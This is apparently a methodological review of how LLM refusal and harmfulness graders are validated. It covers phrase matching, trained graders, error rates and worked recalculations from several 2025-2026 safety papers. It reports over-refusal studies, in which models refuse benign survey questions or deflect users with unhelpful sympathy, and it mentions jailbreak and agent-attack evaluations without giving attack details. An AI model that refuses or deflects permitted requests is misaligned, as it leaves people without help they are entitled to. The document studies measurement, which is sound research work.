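Refusal looks easier to grade than harm because the reader doesn't need to know the subject. Almost anyone can tell whether a model declined to write an amino acid sequence for a toxin, but few people could tell whether the sequence would work. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested graders on both tasks, using the responses of 32 models to 631 toxin-design requests. The best chat-model grader caught only 17.5% of the sequences that software predicted would make plausible, toxic proteins. But on a sample of the responses, a small trained grader agreed with people about which were refusals almost as well as people agreed with each other.

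Refusals also tend to look alike. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. It refused 91 of the requests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Responses like these are easy to grade, while those that neither plainly answer the request nor plainly decline it are difficult.

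### Responses that are hard to label

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests whether a model is more likely to grant a small request just after refusing a larger one. Two chat models from other companies graded each response, using written instructions that cover most of the awkward cases. The examples below follow those instructions, except the last, which is invented.

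| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| The requested content, surrounded by warnings | Complied |
| A narrower version that leaves out the core of the request | Partial |
| Marketing tips, when the user asked for a fake review | Refused |
| A question that the user must answer before the model can continue | Clarify |
| "Lemon juice doesn't cure cancer", when the user asked what ratio works | Complied |
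| "Lemon juice doesn't cure cancer", when the user asked for an advert for the cure | Refused |

The two lemon juice responses are identical, and only the requests differ. A phrase list can't distinguish the two cases because it checks only the response.

Statements that a request is impossible cause a similar problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers refusals of harmful requests as well as responses to requests that lack information, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. If a user asks about a photo that they forgot to attach, "I cannot see a photo" is the right response, and counting it as a refusal will make the model look overcautious.

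Indirect refusals are probably the hardest to spot. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. Many responses offered sympathy, general information or a suggestion to contact a lawyer, but did not help the user do what they had asked about. Pattison and colleagues call these deflections and count them with outright refusals, for a refusal rate of 75.4%. A grader that looked only for outright refusals would report a lower rate.

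Clarifying questions are not refusals, but they can still lower a compliance rate. For example, Jordan counts a response as complied only if both graders label it that way.

### Phrase matching against trained graders

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* checked phrase matching against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. With refusal as the positive label, phrase matching had a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 56.4%.

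| | People: refusal | People: not refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: refusal | 53 | 4 | 57 |
| Phrase list: not refusal | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

A response that contains a listed phrase is nearly always a refusal, but 41 of the 94 refusals contain no listed phrase. Using the list would give a refusal rate of 28.5%, compared with 47% from the human labels. The list's kappa with those labels works out to 0.54.

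The study's main refusal grader did much better, with a kappa of 0.80 with people, compared with 0.81 between people. The grader is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on human judgments of refusal. It comes with SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that models should decline.

Phrase matching looks far better on responses to XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless but sound dangerous. XSTest is convenient for validating refusal graders because the same model answers some of its prompts and refuses others, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues grade refusals with WildGuard, the trained classifier that Chang and colleagues audited. On the XSTest responses where annotators agreed with each other, kappa with people was 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching.

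That last condition probably inflates both graders' scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.54 and 0.80. XSTest prompts are short, direct questions, and models probably decline most of them with a stock apology. A request to design a protein calls for a long technical response, and a model can decline it by discussing the biology, proposing a harmless protein or describing the risks, without using any phrase on the list. The 200 responses also came from 32 models, which differ in their wording.

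Howard and colleagues provide some evidence that wording matters this much. Their method checks whether a response opens with a known refusal phrase, using a standard list plus openings learned from each model's own refusals. It still missed 2.5% of refusals from Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% from Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests with the same four words. The phrase list missed 20.3% of the model's refusals on a wider mix of prompts, which included XSTest and 2,000 prompts from another collection. A phrase list can therefore catch almost all of a model's refusals on one set of requests and miss a fifth of them on a broader one. Across all seven models, only 4.3% of the missed refusals began by complying and declined later. Most opened with a deflection, an objection or refusal wording that wasn't on the list.

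In that study, a panel of three trained graders, rather than people, decided which responses were refusals, so some of the "missed refusals" may be answers the panel mislabelled.

Trained graders can also do well on XSTest and badly elsewhere. WildGuard scored 0.93 on XSTest, but its kappa with human labels was only 0.38 on Chang and colleagues' jailbreak responses. The low agreement may be because small models wrote those responses and refuse in less familiar ways, but a paper that applies WildGuard to jailbreaks still can't rely on the XSTest figure.

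A refusal grader's errors directly affect a refusal rate, but they can have less effect on a measure that applies further checks. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* counts a response towards its final risk measure only if the model complied, the response contains a plausible protein, and software predicts that the protein is toxic. A refusal that the grader misses will usually contain no protein sequence, so the later checks remove it. In a simulation of the grader's errors, the final rate moved by at most 1.5 percentage points.

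### When a grader calls answers refusals

Phrase lists mostly miss refusals. The opposite error can be just as large, and the clearest case comes from a study of survey questions.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each model had to choose a value on the survey's scale, such as 1 to 4. The study's "safety tax" is the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, minus the rate on 47 benign ones. It measures over-refusal because the models were only estimating what people in a country think.

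The refusal grader combined a phrase list with Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter chat model that read the whole response. To test it, three annotators read 500 randomly chosen responses that the grader had labelled refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer, so the grader's precision was 72.8%.

The annotators were unanimous on 130 of the 136 verdicts (kappa 0.976). They knew that the grader had called every response a refusal, since their task was to mark where they disagreed with it. This may have pulled them towards its verdict or made them look harder for mistakes.

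In many of the mislabelled responses, the model hedged before answering. It might say that it had no survey data and then estimate a 3, or decline to give personal opinions and then offer a value as an illustration. In others, the model dropped its assigned role, such as a resident of a particular country, and answered as an AI assistant. Zahraei and colleagues point out that these responses lie between a refusal and a plain answer, so either a yes or a no label loses information.

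The researchers then applied an automatic screen to look for the same mistake in all 218,901 responses that the grader had labelled refusals. They first tried the screen on the 500 hand-checked responses:

| Screen's verdict | Responses | People found a real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probably mislabelled | 138 | 123 |
| Clear refusal | 345 | 0 |
| Neither | 17 | 13 |

(The last row follows from the other two and the total of 136.) On the full set, the screen flagged 79,818 responses, or 36.5%. If it is right as often there as on the sample, about 71,000 of the refusal labels, nearly a third, are wrong.

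The screen flagged 27.6% of the 500 sampled responses but 36.5% of the full set. A random sample of that size would rarely differ from the full set by nine points, so the sample probably had a different mix of models or questions. If so, the screen's accuracy could also be different on the full set.

### What the correction does to an over-refusal rate

Zahraei and colleagues recalculated the safety tax after relabelling the flagged responses as answers.

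| | Grader's labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 models | +7.3 points | +6.2 points |
| FANAR-1.9B | +20.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +27.3 points | +11.6 points |
| Models with a positive tax | 21 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The average barely changes, but FANAR-1.9B goes from one of the more overcautious models to almost neutral. Both models named in the table tend to write long, hedged responses, which the grader misclassified as refusals. Their taxes fell by a combined 34 points, more than the total fall across all 26 models (about 29 points), so the other models' taxes must have risen slightly on average.

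The correction used by Zahraei and colleagues only turns refusals into answers, so it can raise a model's tax only if it removes a larger share of refusals on benign questions than on sensitive ones. They suggest that some taxes rose because the grader had missed some refusals, but the correction cannot add missed refusals.

The average is stable partly because the tax is a difference, so false refusals that are equally common on both kinds of question cancel out. The 36.5% also describes mostly responses that the tax leaves out, because 788 of the 864 questions belong to a middle group that isn't used to calculate it.

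The refusal rates underlying the tax are less certain. The main text reports that models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, based on the grader's original labels. If a third of the refusal labels were wrong in both groups, the true rates would be about 16% and 8%, and the gap would be just under 8 points instead of 11.5. Models would still refuse sensitive questions more often, but the published rates and gap would be too high.

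The annotators read only responses that the grader had labelled refusals, so the study gives no estimate of recall. If the grader also missed refusals, the true refusal rates could be higher than the corrected rates.

### What 50 or 100 human labels can show

Howard and colleagues compared their panel of three graders with people on 50 responses and found 90.0% agreement, with a 95% interval of 78.6% to 95.7%. This result rules out an error rate of one third, but it is consistent with error rates of both 5% and 20%.

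The difference matters because the paper's main result is a 6.4-point gap. Raising a model's temperature makes its word choices more random and weakens its refusals. At high temperature, models still refused 91.9% of the prompts they refuse under ordinary conditions. The new method, which first checks the most likely response and returns it if it is a refusal, raised this to 98.3%.

The panel's errors may favour the new method. For example, the panel might wrongly label an answer a refusal because it opens with "I'm sorry". The new method would return the same text, so the label would stay and count as a preserved refusal. Random sampling would produce a new response, which the panel might label correctly, and this would count as a lost refusal. Fifty labels are too few to estimate how often this happens. Narrowing the interval to about three points either way would take nearly 400 labels,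 and separate estimates for the seven models would take nearly 400 labels per model.

Jordan labelled 100 responses, picking hard ones such as long refusals, refusals without the usual keywords and responses that only one of the graders called a refusal. The two graders agreed on 89 of the 100, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 81 of those 89 (91.0%). Partial answers count as "declined" here.

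| | Human: declined | Human: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders: declined | 59 | 7 | 66 |
| Both graders: complied | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 60 | 29 | 89 |

The graders missed 1 of the 60 refusals but labelled 7 of the 29 complying responses as refusals, a false-positive rate of 24% (95% interval 12% to 42%). Overall agreement was still 91.0% because two thirds of the responses were refusals. Even a small sample can show whether a grader tends to overcount or undercount refusals.

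The human labels for all 100 responses were 66 declined and 34 complied, so the 11 responses on which the graders split must be 6 declined and 5 complied. The study's main rule counts every split response as not complied. Across all 100, it would be right on 87 and mislabel 12 of the 34 complying responses (35%).

These error rates are probably higher than those in the main experiment because the sample was deliberately hard. They affect the main result less than they would affect a single compliance rate, because Jordan compares the same requests with and without an earlier refusal. Jordan also recalculated the effects under four other labelling rules. The effect kept the same direction in eight of the nine models, and the estimates for those eight changed by at most 2.5 points.

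### Which error changes which published figure

Papers usually report the refusal rate either on harmless requests, where it measures over-refusal and lower is better, or on harmful requests, where a high rate is a sign of safety. Some papers count every response to a harmful request that is not a refusal as a successful attack.

False refusals, where the grader labels an answer a refusal, raise the measured refusal rate, so the model looks more overcautious on harmless requests and safer on harmful ones. Missed refusals lower the rate on both, so the model looks less overcautious and less safe.

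The size of each effect depends on how often the model actually refuses. The next table applies two graders to three situations. The first has the phrase list's error rates from the 200 biosecurity responses, where it caught 56.4% of refusals and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the other responses. The second is a hypothetical grader that catches 98% of refusals but wrongly flags 10% of the other responses.

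| Requests | True refusal rate | Phrase list reports | Invented grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cautious model | 95% | 53.8% | 93.6% |
| Harmful, weakly defended model | 40% | 24.8% | 45.2% |
| Harmless | 3% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

If a paper counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, the phrase list raises the cautious model's measured attack success rate from 5% to 46%. The invented grader causes little error on this model, because the model gives few answers that the grader could mislabel. On the weakly defended model, the invented grader makes the refusal rate five points too high, so some successful attacks are not counted.

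On harmless requests, the invented grader gives an over-refusal rate four times the true one. The phrase list also overstates the rate, even though it misses almost half of the refusals. When 97% of responses are answers, a 3.8% false-positive rate mislabels more answers as refusals than there are real refusals.

A refusal grader needs to be checked separately on responses to harmful and harmless requests. Labeled responses to harmful requests mostly test whether the grader finds refusals, and they include few of the ordinary answers that determine an over-refusal rate. XSTest responses are useful because the benchmark has both kinds of prompt.

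### One grader with three different scores

A grader that recognises refusals well may still be poor at the other judgments in the same paper. In *Blind Refusal*, GPT-5.4 classified each response as helping, refusing outright or deflecting. It also recorded whether the response engaged with the reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience, and flagged refusals that cited a harm independent of the rule, such as physical danger from bypassing a safety device.

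Two reviewers checked 200 of these gradings.

| Judgment | Kappa with one reviewer | Kappa with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Helps, refuses or deflects | 0.891 | 0.933 |
| Engages with the case against the rule | 0.591 | 0.514 |
| Cites an independent harm | 0.557 | 0.495 |

The grader agreed with each reviewer on the type of response at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other (0.883). This is good evidence for the 75.4% refusal rate, which depends only on that judgment. It also suggests that a capable chat model with clear definitions can recognise deflections, which phrase lists handle badly.

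GPT-5.4 did much worse on the other two judgments. It erred toward "yes", finding engagement and independent harm more often than the reviewers did. Its "no" answers matched the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time on engagement and 100% on harm. Pattison and colleagues argue that this makes the grader reliable for their purpose, because a "no" on both questions identifies a blind refusal, one that considers neither the rule's merits nor any separate danger.

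That is reasonable for counting blind refusals, but the "yes" labels matter for another of the paper's main findings, that models engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of cases and usually declined anyway. If the grader gave "yes" labels at that rate in the 200 checked gradings, the kappas of 0.514 and 0.591 and the 96% figure would imply that the reviewers saw engagement in only about 36% to 40% of responses. This estimate is rough because the checked sample may have had a different mix of cases, but it casts doubt on the claim that models engage in a majority of cases.

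The harm flag has a similar problem. The grader raised it on about 70% of the responses that didn't help, and Pattison and colleagues consider that rate too high to reflect only refusals that cite a specific harm. Each false flag moves a response out of the blind-refusal group, so the paper may undercount blind refusals.

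## What authors report when they check their own harmfulness graders

Independent tests rarely cover the exact grader, instructions and responses that a paper uses, so readers often depend on the paper's own check. Four such checks from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in what they report.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that accept spoken questions. The defence pushes the model's internal state towards refusal as it answers. The paper uses SORRY-Bench's small trained grader to classify whether each response to a harmful question is unsafe.

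Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested whether models are more likely to comply with harmful requests in Hausa than in English, or when the requests ask about the past or the future. They sent 480 requests to each of three models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses.

*SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on agents that operate a computer. Its grader reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent carried out the malicious action.

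*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents 195 everyday conversations in which a danger emerges gradually. In one, the user cuts raw chicken and later wants to prepare tomatoes on the same board. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, judges whether the tested model handled the danger safely and, separately, whether it was helpful.

The starred figures in the table are calculated from numbers that the authors published.

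| | Lin and colleagues | Said and Sani | Zhang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled sample | 500 | 270 | 100 | 300 |
| How they chose it | Stratified by model and defence, plus two attacks | Stratified random | Stratified random, by agent and defence | Random |
| Labellers | Number not given | Two experts | Number not given | Number not given |
| Labellers blind to grader's verdict | Yes | Not stated | Yes | They inspected the disagreements |
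| Kappa with people | 0.811 | 0.692* | 0.911 | Not given |
| Precision | 81.0%* | 94.4% | 88.9%* | Not given |
| Recall | 98.4%* | 86.5%* | 100% | Not given |
| False-positive rate | 13.7%* | 13.0%* | 5.9%* | Not given |
| Breakdown by category | None | None | None | None |
| Human-human agreement | Not given | Doubtful (see below) | Not given | Not given |

### The fullest report

Lin and colleagues publish the four counts from which a reader can calculate everything else.

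| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Grader: safe | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

The grader wrongly flags 43 of the 314 safe responses, a false-positive rate of 13.7%, and misses 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. On this sample, its labels give an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the human labels. The human labellers didn't know which model had written a response, whether the defence was on, or how the grader had classified the response.

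Lin and colleagues also examined the 43 false positives. In all of them, the model clearly refuses and then adds related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Readers can therefore see which kind of response the grader misjudges, which they couldn't learn from kappa alone. But without a figure for human-human agreement, they can't tell whether a kappa of 0.811 is close to the best any grader could achieve on these responses.

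Lin and colleagues used the 500 labels to check only one of the two graders behind the paper's main results. The other measures helpfulness by counting refusals of harmful and harmless questions with a phrase list that includes "avoid" and "Hello!". An answer about bank statements that advises the user to avoid sharing a password would therefore count as a refusal.

The two graders also contradict each other. On 250 harmful questions to Qwen2-Audio without the defence, the phrase list gives a refusal rate of 62.0% (155 responses), and the trained grader gives an attack success rate of 51.6% (129 responses). These counts add up to 284, so if both graders labelled the same 250 responses, at least 34 were counted as both a refusal and a successful attack. Some may really be both, such as a refusal followed by instructions, but the labels don't show how many.

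### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Lin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 3/500, or 0.6%. The usual definition divides by the unsafe responses only, which gives 3/186, or 1.6%. The difference doesn't matter here because both rates are small.

Said and Sani report a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. Their grader agreed with people on 234 of the 270 responses, so it made 36 errors. Ten errors are 3.7% of 270 and 26 are 9.6%, which adds up to 36, so both rates were calculated out of the whole sample.

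The ordinary rates follow from the published precision of 94.4%. With 10 false positives, the grader must have correctly flagged between 167 and 170 responses to reach that precision. Using 167, the full table is:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Grader: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The false-positive rate is 10/77 = 13.0% and the false-negative rate is 26/193 = 13.5%. Using 170 instead gives 13.5% and 13.3%, so both rates are about 13% either way. The grader wrongly flagged about one in eight safe responses, although Said and Sani describe it as rarely too strict.

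Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between their two experts. The counts in the reconstructed table give the same kappa between the *grader* and the human labels, and no other possible counts produce that value. The match could be a coincidence, but a mislabelled row seems more likely. If so, the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other.

### Whether the errors favour the paper's conclusion

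Authors often use a validation sample to argue that their grader's errors can only make their conclusions too cautious. Supporting that argument requires the ordinary error rates, usually for each condition the paper compares.

Said and Sani argue that their attack success rates are conservative lower bounds because the grader missed 26 unsafe responses. This is true of the overall rate, but Lee and colleagues showed that whether a grader overstates or understates a rate depends on the rate itself. With a false-positive rate of 13.0% and a false-negative rate of 13.5%, the grader overstates true rates below 49% and understates those above it.

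The next table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the reported rates, assuming the same error rates throughout.

| Framing of the request | Reported attack success rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 84.4% | 97.1% |
| Past and future combined | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Present | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Future | 42.8% | 40.5% |

The rate for the future is an overestimate, so it isn't a lower bound. A reader who put the published 3.7% and 9.6% into the formula would get a corrected figure of 45.1% and wrongly conclude that the grader had understated the rate. With the correct inputs, the paper's main finding becomes stronger, because the gap between past and future grows from 41.6 points to 56.6.

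Lin and colleagues argue that because nearly all of the grader's errors are false positives, the reported attack success rates are upper bounds and the benefit of their defence is, if anything, underestimated. The first claim mostly holds, because the grader would overestimate any true rate below about 90%. The second doesn't follow, because the benefit is the difference between two rates, and if both are too high, their difference can be too large or too small.

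If the grader has the same error rates with and without the defence, its errors shrink the measured difference between the two. But the defence changes how the model refuses, and the grader's false positives all come from one style of refusal. SARSteer pushes the model towards the sentence "I cannot assist with that." The grader will make fewer false positives with the defence on if this replaces long, explanatory refusals with short ones, and more if it turns harmful answers into refusals followed by an explanation.

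The reported attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, a drop of 40.8 points. The next table shows what the true drop would be under three invented pairs of false-positive rates, with recall fixed at 98.4%.

| False-positive rate, no defence | False-positive rate, SARSteer | True rate, no defence | True rate, SARSteer | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 49.9% | 0.9% | 49.0 points |
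| 10% | 10% | 47.1% | 0.9% | 46.2 points |
| 25% | 5% | 36.2% | 6.2% | 30.0 points |

The claim is right in the first two rows but wrong in the third. The defence works in all three, so the paper's main conclusion for this model still holds. Smaller effects are less certain. On another model, Voxtral-Mini, the reported rate fell only from 34.0% to 30.0%, and false-positive rates of 17.9% and 12.9% would produce that whole drop even if the true rate were 20% in both conditions.

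The grader's error rates seem to vary, at least between models. For Qwen3-Omni, Lin and colleagues report attack success rates of only 7.2% without the defence and 5.2% with it. If the grader had wrongly flagged 13.7% of this model's safe responses, both rates would have been higher, even if the model had never given an unsafe answer.

The sample of 500 includes responses with and without the defence, but the published counts combine them. Separate counts for the two groups would have tested the claim directly. With around 250 labels in each group, each false-positive rate would be accurate to within five or six percentage points, which is enough to detect a difference like the one in the last row.

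### A test that could not find bias

Zhang and colleagues used a significance test to check whether their grader's errors were one-sided. In 100 labelled runs, the grader's labels matched the human labels on 32 attacks and 64 harmless runs, and the other 4 were all false positives. They report a kappa of 0.911 and a p-value of 0.125 from McNemar's exact test, and conclude that there is no evidence of systematic disagreement.

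McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two labellers disagree. Its p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would split those cases at least as unevenly as observed. Here all four went the same way, so the p-value is the chance of four heads or four tails, which is 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125.

With four disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so this test could not have found bias at the usual 0.05 threshold. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, which give a p-value of 0.031. A grader that made only false positives, at the rate seen here, would usually pass the test on a sample of 100 and fail it on a sample of several hundred.

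The test is more informative when there are more disagreements. Said and Sani's grader clearly errs toward misses, with 26 misses against 10 false positives (p = 0.011). Lin and colleagues' grader clearly errs toward false positives, with 43 against 3 misses (p far below 0.001).

The counts are more informative than the p-value for the agent grader. It flagged 4 of 68 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 5.9% (95% interval 2.3% to 14.2%). False positives inflate the attack's measured success rate, and all four of the grader's errors were false positives. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rate isn't inflated, since the grader didn't overlook any malicious runs, but overlooked runs would make the rate too low.

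These errors barely affect the paper's highest success rates, because when an attack succeeds in about 98% of runs, the grader has almost no harmless runs to misjudge. The errors could matter for the longest chains of tasks. When the attack has to survive across four tasks, the reported success rate averages 6.67%, and a grader with a 5.9% false-positive rate would report nearly that much even if the attack never worked.

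The appendix also makes the validated grader hard to reuse. Zhang and colleagues present a set of instructions as the ones for judging attack success, but under the printed instructions the grader judges whether the agent completed the user's legitimate task and ignores malicious behaviour.

### Labels settled after seeing the disagreements

Deng and colleagues report that, "following manual inspection of disagreements", their grader matched the human judgment of safety in 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%) and of helpfulness in 264 (88.0%).

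When human reviewers reread only the cases where they disagreed with the grader, they probably correct some real mistakes of their own, but the agreement rate cannot fall. Suppose reviewers disagree with a grader on 50 of 300 conversations, then reread those 50 and change their minds on 19. Agreement goes from 83.3% to 89.7%. The reviewers and the grader may have made the same mistakes on some of the other 250 conversations, which nobody rereads.

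Reviewers could avoid this by also rereading a random sample of agreements, without knowing whether each case was an agreement or a disagreement. Authors could also publish the agreement rate from before the second review. Deng and colleagues give only the later rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Their three agreement figures imply that when the grader misjudges safety, it nearly always misjudges helpfulness too, even though its instructions ask for two independent judgments. It matched people on both judgments in 261 of the 300 conversations, so it got at least one wrong in 39. It made 31 mistakes on safety and 36 on helpfulness, 67 in total, so 28 conversations must have had both. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, only about four would have. A model's high helpfulness score is therefore weak confirmation of its high safety score.

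The paper reports how often the grader matched the safety labels, but not whether its 31 mistakes made models look safer or less safe. The average safety rate over all 16 models could therefore be off by up to about 10 points in either direction. That is small compared with the range across models, from 2.91% to 92.65%, but large compared with some of the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5, which is also the grader, ranks first with 92.65%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 92.48%. The labelled sample has about 19 conversations per model, too few to show whether the grader favours its own responses.

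### Agreement between graders instead of agreement with people

Said and Sani had a similar worry because a Gemini model was grading another Gemini model, so they had GPT-4o regrade 150 of the responses. Both graders put Claude Opus 4.5's safety rate at 40.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini grader gave 26.0% and GPT-4o gave 18.0%. Said and Sani call this a kinship bias and conclude that their failure rate for Gemini 3 Pro is too low.

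The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. If the 150 responses were split evenly between the three models, the Gemini grader rated 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 50 responses safe and GPT-4o rated 9 safe. A difference of four responses gives a p-value of at least 0.125 on McNemar's test, as it did for the agent grader. The identical rates for Claude are also weak evidence of agreement, because two graders can each rate 20 of 50 responses safe without choosing the same 20.

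Comparing graders also can't show which one is right. GPT-4o may be too strict with Gemini 3 Pro's responses, and the Gemini grader may be correct. The 270 human labels could help settle this, since about 90 of them should be for each model's responses, but the published validation figures combine all three models.

A grader's own confidence is an even weaker substitute for agreement with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its verdicts an average confidence of 0.99, which Said and Sani take as a sign that it applied their criteria well, but it disagreed with people on 36 of 270 responses (13.3%).

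Some researchers run one grader several times and take the majority. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied how a developer's instructions to a model change its response to the same request. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, to sort the responses into six types, such as compliance, refusal and clarifying question. It labelled each response three times with differently worded grading instructions, and a panel of graders settled the unclear cases.

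Taking the majority of three votes reduces errors that vary from run to run. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the grader always mistakes a certain kind of response for a refusal, all three votes will agree on the wrong label. Agreement between the votes therefore measures the grader's consistency rather than its accuracy.

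The grader in this study also receives only the response, so that the developer's instructions can't influence its verdict. But some labels depend on the request, as with Jordan's two identical responses about lemon juice, and this grader would have to give both the same label on every vote.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis of the six types covers 2,420,427 responses. A sample this large makes chance variation in the overall shares tiny, but it doesn't reduce the grader's systematic errors. The grader, Llama-3.1-8B, is also one of the 13 models in the study, so it grades its own responses alongside those of models such as GPT-6 Astra.

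Agreement between different graders is more useful than repeated votes from one grader, since two unrelated models are less likely to share a mistake. But the audits by Chang and colleagues and by Schwinn and colleagues showed that such agreement is a good sign of a correct grade on ordinary responses and a poor one on hard cases.

### Errors by category

Suppose researchers check a grader on 100 labelled responses in each of five categories, and find the following. All the numbers are invented.

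| Category | Harmful | Caught | Recall | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | 39 | 97.5% | 3 | 96% |
| Violence | 35 | 34 | 97.1% | 2 | 97% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 29 | 96.7% | 3 | 96% |
| Illegal drugs | 35 | 33 | 94.3% | 3 | 95% |
| Health misinformation | 10 | 3 | 30.0% | 1 | 92% |
| All | 150 | 138 | 92.0% | 12 | 95.2% |

The grader misses seven of the ten harmful responses about health, although its overall kappa of 0.89 and overall recall of 92% would make it look excellent in a paper. Accuracy by category wouldn't reveal this either, because 90 of the 100 health responses are harmless and the grader gets 89 of them right.

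The mistake would also distort comparisons between categories, as with the biology and cyber figures in *AI Security Leaderboard*. If a model complied with half of the requests in each category, its measured compliance rate would be 51.3% for fraud and 15.6% for health misinformation.

The remedy is to report recall and the false-positive rate for each category, and the number of harmful responses each figure is based on. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) did more of this than the four reports above. It put the same 500 prompts to ten models in 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them, balanced across languages, models and nine prompt categories.

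Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64 across categories and 0.63 across languages, compared with 0.67 between the annotators themselves. By this measure, GPT-4o agrees with the annotators almost as well as they agree with each other. The figures for individual categories and languages matter more than the averages, because nine categories would still average 0.64 if eight had a kappa of 0.70 and the ninth had 0.16.

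Kappa over four labels doesn't show how often the grader misses unsafe responses. Confusing "safe" with "refusal" lowers kappa as much as confusing "safe" with "unsafe", but only the second changes the unsafe rate. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report a weighted kappa of 0.67, which gives partial credit for near misses. It is comparable to the 0.67 between annotators only if that figure is weighted the same way.

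Even a sample of 3,000 labels contains few unsafe responses for each category in each language. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of all responses unsafe, so the sample should contain about 560 unsafe ones, which is about 62 per category, 47 per language, and 5 per category in each language. The next table shows the same calculation for the other studies, assuming that harmful responses are spread evenly. In the last two rows, the number of harmful responses is estimated from the grader's own labels.

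| Study | Harmful responses in the sample | Groups that the study compares | Harmful responses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 186 | 5 models, with and without the defence | 19 |
| Said and Sani | 193 | 3 models, 2 languages, 4 time framings | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 | 3 agents, 4 defence settings | 3 |
| Deng and colleagues | About 128 | 16 models | 8 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | About 560 | 12 languages, 9 categories | 5 |

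A grader that caught all five harmful responses in a group could still have a true recall as low as 57%, so none of these samples can measure recall in every group. Researchers can get more from the same labels by breaking them down only by the variable their main claim depends on. A paper on a defence would separate responses produced with it from those produced without it, and a study of languages would separate responses by language.

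Said and Sani report that Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa than in English, with unsafe rates of 55.4% and 62.9%, but a difference in grader recall could produce the same gap. Suppose the model gave unsafe responses to 63% of requests in both languages, and the grader caught 92% of them in English but only 80% in Hausa. The reported rates would then be about 55% in Hausa and 63% in English. Average recall would be 86%, as in the validation sample. A grader could plausibly do worse in Hausa, which has far less training text than English. Splitting the 270 human labels by language would give about 135 for each, enough to detect a recall gap of that size in many samples, but not reliably.

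In *IndicSafe*, grader error could also account for much of the main result. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages, and conclude that the models' safety doesn't carry over from one language to another. But a prompt counts as consistent only if all 12 labels match, so even a modest error rate will break most of the matches.

A kappa of 0.64 implies that GPT-4o and the annotators gave the same label to about 76% of responses, if both used the four labels in the proportions that GPT-4o used across all 60,000 responses. Suppose a model behaved identically in every language, and GPT-4o labelled each response correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of 12 correct labels in a row would be 0.76^12, or about 4%, so the model would appear to have a lower consistency rate than the 12.8% that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri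 found.

This calculation exaggerates the problem. Some of the disagreements are the annotators' mistakes, and GPT-4o probably makes similar errors on translations of the same prompt, which would keep more of its labels matching. Some of the inconsistency is surely real, but the 12.8% figure mixes the models' inconsistency with the grader's, and kappa can't separate them. That would require people to label all 12 versions of the response for a sample of prompts, then compare the share of prompts with 12 matching human labels to the share with 12 matching GPT-4o labels.

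## How often published safety results include validation evidence

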